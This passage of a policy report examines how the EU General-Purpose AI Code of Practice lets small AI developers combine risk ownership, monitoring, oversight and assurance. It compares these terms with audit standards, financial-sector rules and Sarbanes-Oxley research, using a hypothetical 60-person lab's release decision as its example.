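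*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), published on 19 December 2024 (European Commission, 2025), sets out separate performance indicators for SMEs and larger companies. An SME would make one member of its executive team responsible for risk management, with "sufficient staffing, time, and support", and part of its supervisory board would oversee the work. Larger companies would appoint a Chief Risk Officer with a well-staffed risk function, and their internal audit function would report directly to the supervisory board members in charge of risk.

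That version already allowed an SME to manage with one executive and a small part of its supervisory board. It did not explicitly ban any company from combining monitoring with research, although larger companies were supposed to follow the three lines model. It was stricter than the final Code on access to information. Supervisory members of every company would have received at least all the information that the company documented for the AI Office, whereas the final Code requires access only in general terms and sets no such minimum. The minimum would have helped a lone supervisory member, who otherwise has to know what to ask for.

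The ban first appeared in March 2025, in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from the same group. Some companies had complained that the second draft was too prescriptive, partly because they had read its indicators as compulsory. The third draft dropped the indicators and set out the four duties in nearly their final form, with terms that would create a presumption of compliance. Its SME sentences on monitoring and assurance are almost identical to the final text.

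Under the third draft, a company could also qualify for the presumption by following one of several published standards instead of the Code's own terms. These included two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IIA's three lines model. A large company could have used this option to avoid the ban, since the IIA's revised model allows one person to hold first and second line roles. The final Measure 8.1 has no such option, though a recital says that signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same matters.

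Between March and July 2025, the drafters loosened the standard terms more than the small-company ones:

- Larger companies no longer needed a central risk function to support the monitoring executive.
- The audit function no longer had to be organisationally independent of the executives, and an "equivalent" would do.
- A board sub-committee could provide assurance in place of a head of internal audit.
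- Internal assurance had to be "appropriate", where the third draft had called for industry best practice.

The gap between the two sets of terms therefore narrowed, and the ban on combining monitoring with research became the main difference.

The final version is stricter in other places. It adds to the presumption the condition that the terms apply "as appropriate for the systemic risks", and Measure 8.3 now refers to the independence of staff who assess risk. The third draft had mentioned only incentives, such as rewards for cautious behaviour. The drafters appear to have moved part of the demand for independence from the rules on organisational structure to the more general language about risk culture, where it also applies to small companies but is harder to enforce.

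The final version also extended the easier terms for SMEs to SMCs, possibly because the Commission had defined that class in May 2025, between the two versions. This made terms written for companies with fewer than 250 employees available, unchanged, to companies with almost three times as many.

The principles in the third draft of the Code include simplified compliance for smaller firms that have less money than the companies at the frontier. This seems intended for start-ups with modest models and small budgets. It does not fit a company with fifty employees and billions of dollars, which can afford a risk officer and an auditor more easily than many firms ten times its size. The final Code does not include this reference to financial resources.

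### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Models already on the market when the obligations began have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). These include Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024.

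The AI Office can now demand documents, commission independent evaluations, require a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Mondaq, 2026). Under the Act, the limit is €15 million if that is higher, so a lab without sales can still be fined. That €15 million is less than 1% of what Safe Superintelligence has raised.

Signing the Code affects how the AI Office uses these powers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) explains that enforcement will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Companies that do not sign must show compliance in another way, for instance by analysing the gaps between their measures and the Code's, and they may receive more requests for information. So a small lab that does not sign may still have to explain how its division of duties compares with Measure 8.1.

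The AI Office has also opened a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report possible violations. This could matter more in a small lab than in a large one, because a researcher whose boss both owns and monitors the risk has few others in the company to tell.

The Commission has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. The chairs and vice-chairs who led work on the safety chapter had asked for regular reviews, emergency updates in rare cases and continuing guidance on how to comply, in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute. In September 2026, the European Commission's page on the Code still offered the July 2025 text. It mentioned guidance on key concepts for general-purpose models and described a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to keep application of the Code consistent.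 That taskforce would be a natural place to settle whether one executive may hold two duties. If the Commission revises the Code, it will invite signatories to sign the new version, but they may decline, and they can withdraw from the Code at any time.

The easier terms may currently matter to very few companies. Euronews reported about 26 signatories at the start (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's list had 21 names, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Accexible was on the list in April but not in September. The list does not show why companies leave or which of those remaining have models with systemic risk. A signature is not reliable evidence of such a model either, because companies without one may sign the safety chapter voluntarily.

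Many of the small signatories almost certainly have no model that the chapter covers. LINAGORA, a French software company, released Lucie, a language model with 7 billion parameters. By the rough formula for training compute, training a model of that size would take about 240 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, roughly sixteen times what DeepSeek used for V3. Black Forest Labs is known for image generators and Pleias for small language models. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, is more likely to have a covered model, but it has not published enough about its training to tell.

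Mistral is the clearest case because it is the only one of the six developers compared earlier that has signed the Code, and Epoch AI estimates that one of its models is at about twice the threshold. If press reports about its revenue are right, Mistral will soon be too large for the easier terms. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and the three Chinese developers have not signed, so at most the AI Office might compare their own arrangements with Measure 8.1.

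## Which duties one person can combine

The four duties can be paired in six ways, and the Code's easier terms let a small company use two of these pairs at once, with one person as owner and monitor and another as overseer and assurer. Each combination removes a check, and because the checks catch different mistakes, it matters which duties a lab combines.

Auditors have worked on this problem longer than AI regulators have. The IIA covered combined roles in general terms in its 2020 model, and its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) contain detailed requirements for professional internal auditors. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, a new statement replaced the 2020 paper on 8 July 2026, but the core of the model seems to have survived. Protecht, a risk software company, found no material change in its commentary *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026).

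| One person is | Error that goes uncaught | Position under the IIA's model and Standards |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and monitor | A weak test, or a risk the owner never thought of | Allowed |
| Owner and assurer | A flattering account of the owner's own controls | Ruled out |
| Owner and overseer | A decision to accept too much risk | A chief executive may sit on the board, or even chair it |
| Monitor and assurer | A gap in the monitoring itself | Allowed if an outsider gives assurance on the monitoring |
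| Monitor and overseer | Monitoring with too little time or staff | No specific rule |
| Overseer and assurer | A misleading picture from management, and the board's own mistakes | No specific rule, but the board should set up an internal audit function |

If the head of research also provides the assurance, the board may mistake management's opinion for an independent one. Under Standard 2.2, the IIA presumes that auditors' objectivity about an activity is impaired for twelve months after they stop running it. A lab that trains several models a year would struggle to find an insider who meets that standard, because almost everyone who understands the evaluations has worked on them recently. New recruits are the main exception. Reporting lines can also impair objectivity. One example in the Standards is an audit head who audits the treasury while reporting to the chief financial officer,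 who runs it. The equivalent at a lab is an auditor whose leave and expenses the head of research approves.

A founder who both runs research and supervises it may know how dangerous a model is and release it anyway. A risk officer and an auditor could both notice, but they could not report it to anyone with the power to overrule the founder.

Combining monitoring with oversight is probably the least harmful of the six combinations. An outside director who reviews test results every week is still separate from the risk owner, and a chief executive usually cannot dismiss her as easily as he could dismiss an employee. However, if she spends too little time on the reviews, she would have to report her own failure, and after a few months she may start to think like a manager.

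### Owner and monitor

The one advantage of having an owner monitor her own work is that she has more information. A separate risk officer often sees only what the researchers show him, while an owner such as the head of research can see everything. She is well placed to catch slips like a corrupted file or a test that crashed halfway.

Someone who checks her own work is badly placed to catch mistakes in her reasoning. If she believes that a model can't do something, she'll design a short test for it, and it will confirm her belief. Going over the results again doesn't help, because the mistake is in the choice of test.

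The IIA suggests making whoever monitors risk accountable mainly to the board, to give the monitoring some independence. This works well for a separate risk officer. When the risk owner is also the monitor, reporting to the board means that someone else hears her findings, but it doesn't help her notice risks she has missed.

A lab may also combine ownership and monitoring unintentionally. Marks argues in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that the 2026 wording makes the boundary between the first two lines hard to find. Information security staff, for instance, do first line work when they design and operate controls, and second line work when they challenge how other people manage risk. Similarly, a safety team at an AI lab may build the filter that blocks dangerous requests and then test whether it works. In that case the safety lead owns the filter and nobody independent of the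 safety lead monitors it, even though the organisation chart shows the safety lead as separate from the head of research.

Protecht proposes a simpler division: the first line makes decisions, the second improves their quality, and the third gives assurance on how people make them. At a lab, this would mean whoever chose or built a safeguard should not also monitor it. A sixty-person company can apply that rule to each safeguard separately, even if it cannot afford a risk department.

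### Monitor and assurer

Suppose a safety lead writes the test plan, reviews the results, and tells the board once a year whether the lab's testing is adequate. She will catch a researcher who skipped a test. But if her plan omits a whole kind of risk, such as what the model does when it works unattended for several days, she will miss the omission and tell the board that everyone followed the plan.

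The IIA's rules are most detailed here because auditors often take on extra work. Under Standard 7.1, an audit head with a continuing second job must record that job and its safeguards in the internal audit charter, which sets out the auditors' authority. Another source, such as a competent outside firm that reports independently to the board, must provide assurance on the second job. If the job is temporary, an independent third party must provide that assurance until the job ends and for twelve months afterwards. A start-up that asks its new audit head to run risk management for six months, until it can hire someone, therefore needs independent assurance on risk management for eighteen months. One example the IIA gives is an audit head who takes on a second job because the organisation is too small to afford a separate compliance function.

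The combination is therefore permissible but saves less than it seems to, since the lab replaces a salary with a contract.

It is also common for heads of internal audit to have second line duties. The IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise* reports a late 2025 survey of more than 3,000 internal audit and risk professionals, in which 32% said their head of internal audit had at least some. Of those, 57% said the duties included enterprise risk management, the company-wide version of the safety lead's job. Only 20% of respondents believed that shared duties in their organisation might threaten the auditors' independence. That is not very reassuring, because many respondents were auditors judging their own independence, and the concern about shared duties is that auditors end up reviewing themselves.

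In written answers, some respondents warned that auditors gradually take on management's role when they do continuous monitoring or work that nobody else has claimed. A young company has a lot of unclaimed work, and a capable auditor is an obvious person to give it to. Other respondents described an "audit will catch it" attitude, in which staff become less careful because they expect someone to check their work later.

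Governance professionals disagree about how freely companies should combine the two roles. The Society for Corporate Governance's *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026) accepted that internal audit sometimes takes on second line work but asked the IIA not to present this as a default. The IIA reaffirmed in its summary of the final statement that safeguards must be in place. Protecht called the safeguards sensible but doubted that they settle every concern about self-review.

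Staff shares are a problem for auditors as well as for risk officers. Under the Standards, financial ties, including investments, can create real or apparent conflicts of interest, and the IIA warns against tying an auditor's pay to the revenue growth of the activity under review. An audit head with a large option grant would gain from every successful release. Paying that person only a salary is an easy fix, though it may make the post harder to fill.

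### Overseer and assurer

The easier terms let the board judge the company's risk processes itself, whereas in the IIA model it relies on reports from others, including internal audit. The IIA's rules on combined roles deal with auditors who take on other work, so they offer a lab little guidance on a director who takes on the auditing.

The main error that goes uncaught is an important omission from an otherwise accurate management report. Even a careful director cannot question a test that the report doesn't mention. An auditor can find the omission by comparing the report with the records.

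The board's own mistakes also go uncaught. Suppose the director approves a release in March and in September has to judge whether the process behind it was adequate. If she criticises the process, she also criticises her own approval. Auditors call this self-review bias. It affects a conscientious director as much as a careless one, and may affect her more because she remembers how much effort she put into the original decision.

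A director could in principle do audit work by reading test transcripts, interviewing engineers and choosing her own samples, but an outside director would probably lack the time. If she gives the lab two days a month, she has twenty-four days a year for everything, including board meetings, fundraising and hiring, and a single set of capability tests might produce thousands of transcripts. She would also need enough technical knowledge to recognise a bad test, which few outside directors have.

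### A release decision at a 60-person lab

The following example is hypothetical. A lab with sixty employees wants to release a model that can plan and troubleshoot laboratory work, and the main worry is that it might help someone to grow a dangerous pathogen. The preparations have three faults:

- The testers ran the model without web search, which customers will have.
- They planned eleven tests but ran out of time for one, and the summary covers only the ten they ran.
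- The filter that blocks dangerous requests works well in English, but nobody has tried it in any other language.

At first two people hold all the roles at the lab. The head of research owns and monitors the risk, and an outside director oversees the company and provides the assurance. On Monday the head of research sends the director a two-page summary reporting that the model stayed below the danger threshold on all ten tests. On Thursday the director asks whether ten tests are enough and how often the filter fails. The head of research answers both questions honestly, and the director agrees to the release, although all three faults remain.

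Now the lab adds a safety lead and a hired auditor. The safety lead did not design the tests, so she tries the model as a customer would and notices that web search was off when they were run. She asks for the tests to be rerun with it on, which will take eight days. The head of research, who has already announced a launch date, refuses. The safety lead sends a written objection to the director, who now has two accounts of the same tests and sides with her. With web search on, the model does much better on two of the tests, so the lab strengthens its safeguards before the launch.

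The auditor does not attend the release meeting. She compares the test plans with the results twice a year, and in one of these reviews she finds that the eleventh test is missing. She tells the director, who orders the test. Depending on when the review takes place, the model may already have been on sale for months.

The filter fault survives all four people. They all work in English, and it doesn't occur to any of them to try another language.

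In this example, the safety lead catches the error caused by combining ownership with monitoring, and the auditor catches the error caused by combining oversight with assurance. If the lab could afford only one of them, the safety lead would probably be the better choice, because she is there before the release and gives the director a second account. But she would have found the missing test only if she had kept the original plan and thought to check it.

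### What a second reviewer is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the head of research has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw and the safety lead, who knows the model less well, has a 30% chance. If their errors are independent, adding the safety lead cuts the chance that the flaw is missed from 20% to 6% (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06).

Colleagues' errors are rarely independent. They read the same papers, sit in the same meetings and look at the same charts. The general formula is:

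P(both miss) = pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Here p and q are the two people's miss probabilities, and r is the correlation between their errors. At r = 0.5, the result is 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.183, or about 15%.

| Who reviews the owner's work | Chance that the flaw gets through | Share of the owner's misses caught |
|---|---|---|
| The owner herself | 20% | None |
| A colleague whose errors correlate with hers at 0.5 | About 15% | About 24% |
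| A reviewer whose errors are independent of hers | 6% | 70% |

The middle row is probably closest to a small lab where the safety lead used to work for the head of research. In that row, the safety lead catches only about a quarter of what the head of research misses, even though he is a good reviewer on his own.

An independent reviewer can catch more of the owner's misses than a more skilled one. If an outsider misses half of all flaws but makes errors unrelated to the owner's, the chance that both miss a flaw is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, compared with 15% with the skilled colleague.

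Adding a reviewer can also make a missed flaw more likely. Suppose the head of research becomes less careful because she expects the safety lead to catch her mistakes, and her miss rate doubles from 20% to 40%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss the flaw is about 23%, higher than the 20% when she worked alone.

The calculation assumes that a reviewer who sees a flaw will report it. If the independent reviewer keeps quiet half the time, 13% of flaws get through instead of 6%. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which delay safe releases. Schuett reports a standard criticism of the three lines model, that extra layers of oversight may reduce risk but make the organization less efficient.

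### What separation costs in staff

Separating these duties under the Code's standard terms takes about five people, which is 10% of the staff at a 50-person lab but only 0.1% at a 5,000-person company.

The 10% overstates the burden, though. Two of the five are supervisory directors, who usually aren't employees, and a lab of any size already has a head of research. That leaves two extra staff, a monitoring executive and a head of internal audit, or 4% of a 50-person lab. In the 60-person example, the auditor is external, so the only new employee is the safety lead, less than 2% of the staff.

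Many internal audit teams are also small. In the IIA survey, 42% of respondents worked in organisations whose internal audit function had five people or fewer, and 8% had a function of one person. When an auditor has a conflict of interest, the options the IIA lists are to assign another auditor, postpone the job, change its scope or outsource it. A lab with only one auditor can't use the first option.

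### Does everyone see everything?

People who run small labs might object that separating these duties solves a problem only large companies have. In an office of sixty people, any engineer can open the test results, and the whole research team reads the same chat channels. Twenty people might look at a bad result, and none of them needs the title of monitor to do so.

Suppose ten engineers glance at the results and each has a one in ten chance of noticing a flaw. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. That is nearly as high as the independent reviewer's 70%, at no extra expense.

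But noticing a flaw only helps if someone speaks up. If each engineer who notices has a three in ten chance of saying so, the probability that anyone raises the flaw falls to 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Each may assume that a colleague has already mentioned it, or that the head of research must have a reason. They also hold shares in the company and know the launch date, which may make them reluctant to raise problems. Their chances of noticing aren't independent either, because they are all looking at the same chart. If web search was off during the tests, the chart looks normal to all ten.

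The argument best supports combining ownership with monitoring, since colleagues can do some of the monitoring informally. It gives little support for combining oversight with assurance, because the outside director is not in the office or the chat channels, and what everyone in the lab can see reaches her only if somebody decides to send it.

A lab that believes the argument can easily check it. The director could ask three engineers who did not run the last set of tests which tests gave the most worrying results and what changed because of them. If none of the three knows, the results were open to everyone but few people looked.

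### Compensating controls

A lab that has to combine duties can add compensating controls, checks meant to make up for the missing separation. Four of them are cheap enough for a company of 60 people.

With a second signature, the head of research can't approve a release alone, and someone else, such as the head of engineering or the finance director, must also sign. This stops a release that skipped a required step, and it makes the head of research explain the decision to another person. It fails when the second person signs without checking. A finance director who reads only the summary won't catch the mistakes in it, and he probably wants the launch revenue as much as anyone.

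A dissent log lets staff record disagreements where the director can read them and the owner cannot edit them. In the example, it would have preserved the safety lead's objection even if she had lost the argument. But people can only log what they have noticed, and some will keep quiet because a small team offers little anonymity. An empty log is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that everyone agreed or that nobody dared to write anything.

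Direct access to an outside director lets staff bypass the managers they are worried about. The IIA expects the audit head to meet the board without management at least once a year and considers quarterly meetings good practice. A lab with no auditor could give its safety lead the same meetings. The director will hear about disagreements that management would have left out, but may not be able to tell who is right when the dispute is technical. The meetings also won't reveal problems that the safety lead has missed.

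The fourth control is a reviewer who took no part in the training run. This person can catch mistakes in reasoning that the owner can't see in her own work, and should be less likely to make the same ones. The reviewer still has the same employer and probably the same kind of shares, and may want to join the head of research's next project. A small lab also runs out of suitable people. If twenty employees could do the review and fifteen of them worked on the model, five are left, and some of them will be needed for the next run. If the lab borrows the IIA's twelve-month rule, anyone who joins a run can't review that work for a year after leaving it.

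The last two controls compensate most for having one person both own and monitor a risk. None of the four gives the director someone to examine the records for her. She can do a little of this herself, for instance by picking three tests each quarter, reading the raw results and phoning the people who ran them. To find the missing eleventh test, she would also have to ask for the original plan.

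## What small financial firms and listed companies show

Small financial firms and small listed companies have combined duties for decades, and their regulators have had to decide how much of this to allow. An investment adviser with twelve staff can't easily spare one to do nothing but check the others. A listed manufacturer with three people in its accounts department may have one who both approves invoices and pays them. EU rules let small investment firms drop some separation requirements if they can show that their checks still work, though the guidelines for banks are stricter about internal audit. US securities law exempts small listed companies from an outside check on their financial controls. US companies also have to disclose serious weaknesses in those controls, which has allowed researchers to count them.

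### Investment firms

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) requires every EU investment firm, such as a broker, portfolio manager or financial adviser, to have a permanent compliance function. The function monitors whether the firm obeys financial markets law, advises staff on that law, and reports to the management body at least once a year. This is close to what the Code calls support and monitoring. Article 22 sets five conditions to protect the function's independence, and a small firm may set aside two of them. Articles 23 and 24 cover risk management and internal audit.

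| Requirement | Can a firm set it aside because of its scale? |
|---|---|
| Compliance staff have the authority, resources, expertise and access to information they need | No |
| The management body appoints and replaces the compliance officer | No |
| Compliance staff report directly to the management body when they find a significant risk of a breach | No |
| Compliance staff take no part in the services they monitor | Yes, with conditions |
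| The way the firm sets their pay does not compromise their objectivity | Yes, with conditions |
| The firm has an independent risk management function | Yes, if the firm can show that its risk policies meet the rules without one |
| The firm has a separate, independent internal audit function | Yes, where one would not be "appropriate and proportionate" |

To use the exemption for compliance staff, a firm must show that the requirement is disproportionate to the nature, scale and complexity of its business and the range of its services, and that its compliance function would still be effective without it. It must then assess whether the arrangement has made compliance less effective, and review that assessment regularly. In the twelve-person advisory firm, the compliance officer could therefore advise clients herself and take a share of the profits. She could still take problems straight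 to the management body, and only that body could replace her. If the management body consists of the two founders she works beside every day, these safeguards protect her less than they would in a bigger firm.

None of these articles sets a headcount or turnover limit, so a firm has to make its own case for the exemption and may have to defend it to a supervisor.

Under the Code, by contrast, any signatory within the SME or SMC limits can use the easier terms without first showing that they suit it, and the AI Office would have to argue that two people are too few for the systemic risks of the signatory's model. The Code also has no equivalent of the three protections that investment firms can't drop, at least for a lab that gives monitoring to its Head of Research. If Article 22 applied to that lab, the Head of Research could still monitor her own tests, but the lab would have to show that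 her monitoring worked and keep checking that it did.

The investment firm rules treat internal audit more like the Code does. A firm that is too small for an audit function doesn't need a substitute for one. Its senior managers must still periodically review whether its procedures work, and they receive written reports on compliance, risk management and internal audit matters at least once a year. Any supervisory body also receives written reports. Small investment firms and small AI developers can therefore both do without an auditor and rely on the people in charge to judge the firm's controls.

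### Banks keep internal audit separate

Banks have less freedom under the 2021 guidelines on internal governance from the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that writes common guidance for banks and their supervisors. Depending on its size and complexity, a bank may combine risk management with compliance, but it should not combine internal audit with either. The EU's banking directive also lets a small bank give the job of head of risk to a senior person who has another role, if there is no conflict of interest.

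Risk management and compliance are both second-line roles, and neither normally checks the other, so a bank that merges them loses little. Internal audit reviews both, so an auditor who also ran compliance would be reviewing her own work.

The 1995 collapse of Barings, a British merchant bank, is the best-known example of the danger of combining duties. Nick Leeson traded futures for the bank in Singapore and also ran the office that settled and recorded his trades. He hid his losses in an error account until they passed £800 million, more than the bank could absorb. The Singapore office was a small part of Barings, and hiring a separate head of settlements there would have added one salary to the bank's costs.

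The EBA has revised its guidelines, and the new version will apply two months after the EBA publishes it in all EU languages, according to A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026). The law firm's list of key changes omits the rule on combining control functions but includes a mapping of duties, which a small AI lab could copy with little effort. Each bank must record who does what, in a way suited to its size and complexity, so that it can spot gaps between people's roles and the bank's activities. The management body approves the mapping, and supervisors can ask for it. Each senior person also gets a single statement of their duties, covering every role they hold at that bank. At a lab, the Head of Research's statement would show both risk ownership and monitoring.

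The revised guidelines also cover conflicts of interest when a chief executive becomes chair of the same bank, moving from owning risks to overseeing them. The EBA simplified this part after complaints that its draft was too prescriptive. A&O Shearman reports that the simplified version has a narrower scope and a shorter cooling-off period. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the EBA expects banks to make every effort to comply.

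### COSO's substitutes for a second person

US listed companies must maintain internal control over financial reporting, the checks that keep their published accounts reliable. Many base these checks on a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of accounting and auditing associations. In April 2006, a committee advising the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, argued for relief for smaller companies "unless and until" someone developed a framework that recognised their needs. COSO replied to the committee in May (COSO, 2006) and soon afterwards published guidance for smaller public companies, *Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2006).

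COSO defined "smaller" companies by their characteristics, not by a number. Those in the extract printed by Compliance Week include managers who own a large share of the business, few layers of management, staff with a wide range of duties, and limited resources for support work such as law, accounting and internal audit. These characteristics describe a sixty-person AI lab quite well, except for the simpler transaction systems that COSO also listed.

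The guidance held small companies to the same standard as large ones. When COSO released the draft, a representative of the IIA told Compliance Week that the same 26 principles of good control were valid for companies of all sizes, but that small ones would apply them differently. According to a summary by Posner, of the law firm Cooley, COSO suggested four activities managers could use to make up for limited segregation of duties. The table's last column gives the closest equivalent of each at an AI lab.

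| COSO's suggestion | In an accounts department | At an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Review system reports | The manager reads a list of every payment | A director reads an automatic log of every test run, including the abandoned ones |
| Select transactions and check the documents behind them | The manager picks twenty payments and asks for the invoices | A director picks three test results and reads the transcripts |
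| Oversee counts of stock or other assets and compare them with the records | Staff count the goods in the warehouse | Someone from another team reruns a few tests and compares the scores |
| Review reconciliations | The manager compares the cash book with the bank statement | A director compares the test plan and the cloud provider's bill with the reported results |

These checks work well in an accounts department because the bookkeeper doesn't control the bank statement or the goods on the shelves. A lab has fewer outside records to compare its own with. The computing bill might show that staff ran more tests than they reported, and the test plan would show that the eleventh test was missing in the example of the 60-person lab. But staff can't count a model's dangerous capabilities as they would count stock. If the testers left web search off, a rerun with the same settings would give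 the same reassuring score. These checks are therefore better at catching false or incomplete reports than at catching weak tests, and most of them overlap with the compensating controls already described.

COSO also saw a benefit in the dominant leader who controls almost everything at many small companies. This leader may know the business well enough to notice an odd number in a report, just as a founder who has trained models for ten years may notice an odd test result. But this knowledge helps to check everyone's work except the founder's. COSO suggested specific protocols for the risk that a leader overrides the controls, and noted that directors of small companies may also know the business well enough to supervise it closely.

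### The exemption from auditor attestation

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires a listed company's managers to assess its financial controls every year. Section 404(b) adds an attestation, a separate opinion on those controls from the company's outside auditor.

Small companies objected from the start, mainly because much of the cost is fixed. If an attestation cost $500,000 regardless of company size, it would take 1% of sales at a company with $50 million in sales and 0.01% at one with $5 billion. The SEC temporarily exempted companies whose public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors, was below about $75 million. The Dodd-Frank Act made the exemption permanent in 2010, according to *Was Dodd-Frank Justified in Exempting Small Firms from Section 404b Compliance?* Congress and the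 SEC have since extended it to some larger companies, including many with low revenue.

In May 2026, the SEC proposed to go much further. Only companies with a public float of at least $2 billion for two years in a row would still need the attestation (Goodwin Procter, *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*). The SEC estimates that these companies make up 19.2% of US public companies (Filepoint, 2026). The managers of every listed company would still have to assess its controls (Weaver, *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*).

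Like the Code's easier terms on assurance, the exemption leaves a company's own leaders to judge its controls. But the Code gives this task to supervisory board members, who should at least be independent of the work, while section 404(a) gives it to management.

### What researchers found

The most detailed evidence about small companies and separated duties is two decades old. In *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, Ge and McVay (2005) studied 261 companies that disclosed at least one material weakness between August 2002 and November 2004. A material weakness is a flaw in a company's controls that leaves more than a remote chance of a significant error in its accounts. They sorted 493 weaknesses from these disclosures by type. The companies were less profitable than other listed companies and smaller, with a median book value of $40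 million against $101 million for the rest.

Of the 261 companies, 45 reported that they lacked segregation of duties. The smallest companies might be the most likely to report this, because they have the fewest people to share the work. Ge and McVay split the companies with available market values into five equal groups by size, and the table shows what share of the reports of each problem came from the smallest and largest groups.

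| Type of weakness | Companies | Share in the smallest fifth | Share in the largest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting policies and period-end reporting | 54 | 29.6% | 18.5% |
| Reconciling accounts | 40 | 27.5% | 17.5% |
| Training and staff expertise | 68 | 26.5% | 16.1% |
| Segregation of duties | 39 | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Recording revenue | 48 | 2.1% | 27.1% |

Small companies had more trouble than larger ones with expertise and routine bookkeeping, but a lack of segregation of duties was spread almost evenly across company sizes. Ge and McVay note that companies with this weakness sometimes, but not always, had too few accounting staff. Some larger companies in the sample presumably had enough people to separate the duties but had not done so.

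Despite the even spread, a lack of segregation may still be more common among small companies in general, because the five groups contain only companies that reported a weakness, and these were small to begin with. Each group also has only seven or eight of the 39 companies. The data depend on what managers found and chose to disclose. After allowing for size, complexity and profitability, Ge and McVay found that companies with large audit firms were more likely to report a weakness, perhaps because those firms looked harder. Problems at small companies whose auditors looked less closely may therefore be missing from the data.

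Banks and insurers made up 22.1% of listed companies but only 9.2% of those with a weakness. Ge and McVay attribute this to a 1991 law that already required US banks to report on their controls and have accountants check the reports. Banks and insurers accounted for 7.6% of all the weaknesses, but for 14.3% of those in segregation of duties and 13.6% of those in reconciling accounts. Despite the 1991 law, banks had not entirely solved the problem of segregating duties. In 1998 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, had named poor segregation of duties as a major cause of large losses.

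*Determinants of weaknesses in internal control over financial reporting* (Doyle, Ge and McVay, 2007), a later study with a larger sample, examined 779 companies that disclosed weaknesses in internal control between August 2002 and 2005. These companies tended to be smaller, younger, financially weaker, more complex, growing quickly or restructuring. The more serious weaknesses, which affected the whole company instead of a single account, were concentrated in smaller, younger and financially weaker companies.

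AI labs are usually young, growing fast and doing complicated work. Most are also unprofitable, but losses are a weaker sign of poor controls at a lab with billions in the bank than at a manufacturer that is running out of money. Ge and McVay traced most control weaknesses to a lack of resources for accounting, and some small labs have far more money than good controls would cost. The findings on age and growth probably apply better to labs. A company that doubles its staff every year has to keep reassigning duties, and may give a job to whoever is free when someone else should hold it.

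*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) measured the cost of the rules by comparing companies on either side of the exemption limits. US companies with a public float under $75 million could delay compliance with section 404, and foreign companies under $700 million could delay the auditor's attestation. A company with a float of $74 million is much like one with $76 million, so a difference between the two groups is probably the effect of the law. Section 404 made companies report their earnings more conservatively, as Congress intended, but it also imposed costs. On balance, compliance reduced the market value of small firms.

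RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reports more mixed results for small firms. Audit costs were already a heavier burden on them than on larger firms before the Act, and the gap widened afterwards. The researchers found both positive and negative effects and could not tell which would matter more.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

When a financial regulator relaxes a rule, it removes one check out of several, and outsiders still oversee the firm. A listed company that is exempt from section 404(b) still has an independent auditor examine its accounts every year, and the auditor can refuse to approve them. An investment firm needs a licence before it can do business, and a supervisor can ask it to justify its lack of a risk function.

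Small AI developers face fewer outside checks than small financial firms and listed companies do. The AI Office can demand documents and commission evaluations, but it does not license models before release, and no law requires an independent firm to audit a model's safety every year. If a two-person lab misjudges a model's risks, the first outsider to review that decision may be the official who reads its Model Report.

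Outside auditors can't always make up for a company's weak controls. Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007), in *Accruals quality and internal control over financial reporting*, examined the accruals of 705 companies with material weaknesses in their controls. Accruals are amounts a company records before the money arrives or leaves, such as unpaid customer bills. Companies with weak controls tended to estimate accruals badly, so the recorded amounts didn't match the cash that followed. The link came from company-wide weaknesses, which auditors find hard to work around. An auditor can do extra tests on one unreliable account, but can't easily do the same for a company where one person approves and records everything. An outside evaluator of a small lab would face the same difficulty if the Head of Research chose which tests, data and staff the evaluator saw.

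The harm from a failure is also usually smaller in finance. The National Law Review gives the SEC's estimate that the companies exempt under the 2026 proposal would be 80.8% of public companies but only 6.5% of the total public float. Dividing each group's share of the float by its share of companies shows how different the average members are:

(93.5 ÷ 19.2) ÷ (6.5 ÷ 80.8) ≈ 60

The average company that still needed an attestation would have about sixty times the public float of the average exempt one. An accounting fraud at an exempt company could ruin its investors, but they could lose no more than they had put in. EU countries also run compensation schemes that cover clients, up to a limit, when an investment firm fails and can't return their money. Millions of people can use an AI model whether fifty or five thousand employees made it. DeepSeek had about 200 staff when its app reached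 the top of Apple's US download chart in January 2025. If thieves copied a small lab's most capable model, the damage would depend on what the model could do. Headcount can be a poor guide to risk in finance too. The losses in Barings' small Singapore office depended on how much of the bank's money Leeson could risk.

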